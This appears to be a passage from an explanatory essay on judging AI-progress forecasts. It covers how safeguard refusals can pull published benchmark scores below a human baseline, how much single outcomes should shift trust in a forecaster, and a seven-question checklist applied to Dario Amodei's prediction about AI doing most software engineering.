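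Refusals caused by safeguards can determine whether a score counts as superhuman. Suppose people score 85% on a test and a model would score 90% without safeguards. If safeguards make the model refuse 8% of the questions and the evaluator marks these as wrong, its score falls to about 83% ($0.92 \times 0.90$). The published result would then be below the human baseline even though the company's internal result was above it.

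A forecaster should estimate the chance that a good enough model will exist and the chance that, if it does, someone will publish a qualifying score in time. If these are 80% and 50%, the chance of a published result is 40%. An insider who says "AI will be able to do this by January" and an outsider who bets against a published score can both be reasonable.

Withholding models also makes the public record less smooth. When a developer releases a model it has held back for several months, all that progress becomes public in one day. An outsider who saw no progress during those months might have concluded that it had stalled.

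### How much one outcome should change your mind

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. The outcome was $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times as likely under the first forecast, so the odds that the first forecaster is the better guide should rise by a factor of 1.8. A reader who initially put the chance of that at one in ten should raise it only to about one in six after this single success.

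If the event doesn't happen, the factor is $0.5/0.1 = 5$ in favor of the cautious forecaster. A forecaster who says 90% needs nearly three successes to make up for one failure. Bold forecasters should therefore lose trust faster than they gain it, unless their events happen about nine times in ten.

Ten independent successes would multiply the odds by

$$1.8^{10} \approx 357.$$

The reader who started at 10% would then be about 98% sure. But the factor stays near 1.8 if all ten were benchmark records set by the same new model, and would be about 3.2 if they came from two unrelated releases.

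Amodei gave no probability for his prediction about code, but Redwood Research read it as roughly a 65% chance within six months. The prediction failed, and that failure was $0.50/0.35 \approx 1.4$ times as likely under a 50% forecast as under a 65% one. The reviewer, who had expected a longer wait, estimated the ratio in his own favor at a little more than two (slightly over one bit). Ratios this small are a reason to trust Amodei's next prediction somewhat less, but not to ignore it.

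### Questions to ask, with an example

Amodei made another such claim at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to Fortune, he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering. As of late November 2026, about two months remain before the end of that range.

1. **What exactly would make it true?** "Most" could refer to lines of code, tasks or working hours, and "handling" could include work that a person plans and approves.
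2. **Where do things stand today?** Globaia reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, with a person approving the results. None of the work was fully automated. Epoch AI rates writing and reviewing code at leading AI companies as already led by AI.
3. **What could change before the deadline?** The waiting-time formula gives nearly a 60% chance of a new record on Epoch's index within nine weeks. A better model wouldn't by itself change how thousands of software companies work by January.
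4. **Does the claim depend on a public release?** An unreleased model could make it true inside one company, but not across the industry.
5. **What might the speaker know, and what might he gain?** Amodei can see unreleased models and how his engineers use them. He also runs a company whose value depends partly on how soon people expect AI to do this work.
6. **How did his similar claims turn out?** His 2025 prediction about code was too early, and he then described it as true.
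7. **How much should the result count?** He said "may" and gave no probability, so even a clear outcome would say little about his calibration.

The claim has probably come true already if it means that AI writes most code at the leading AI companies under human supervision. But if it means that AI does most of the world's software engineering from start to finish, even a 5% chance by the end of January seems too high.
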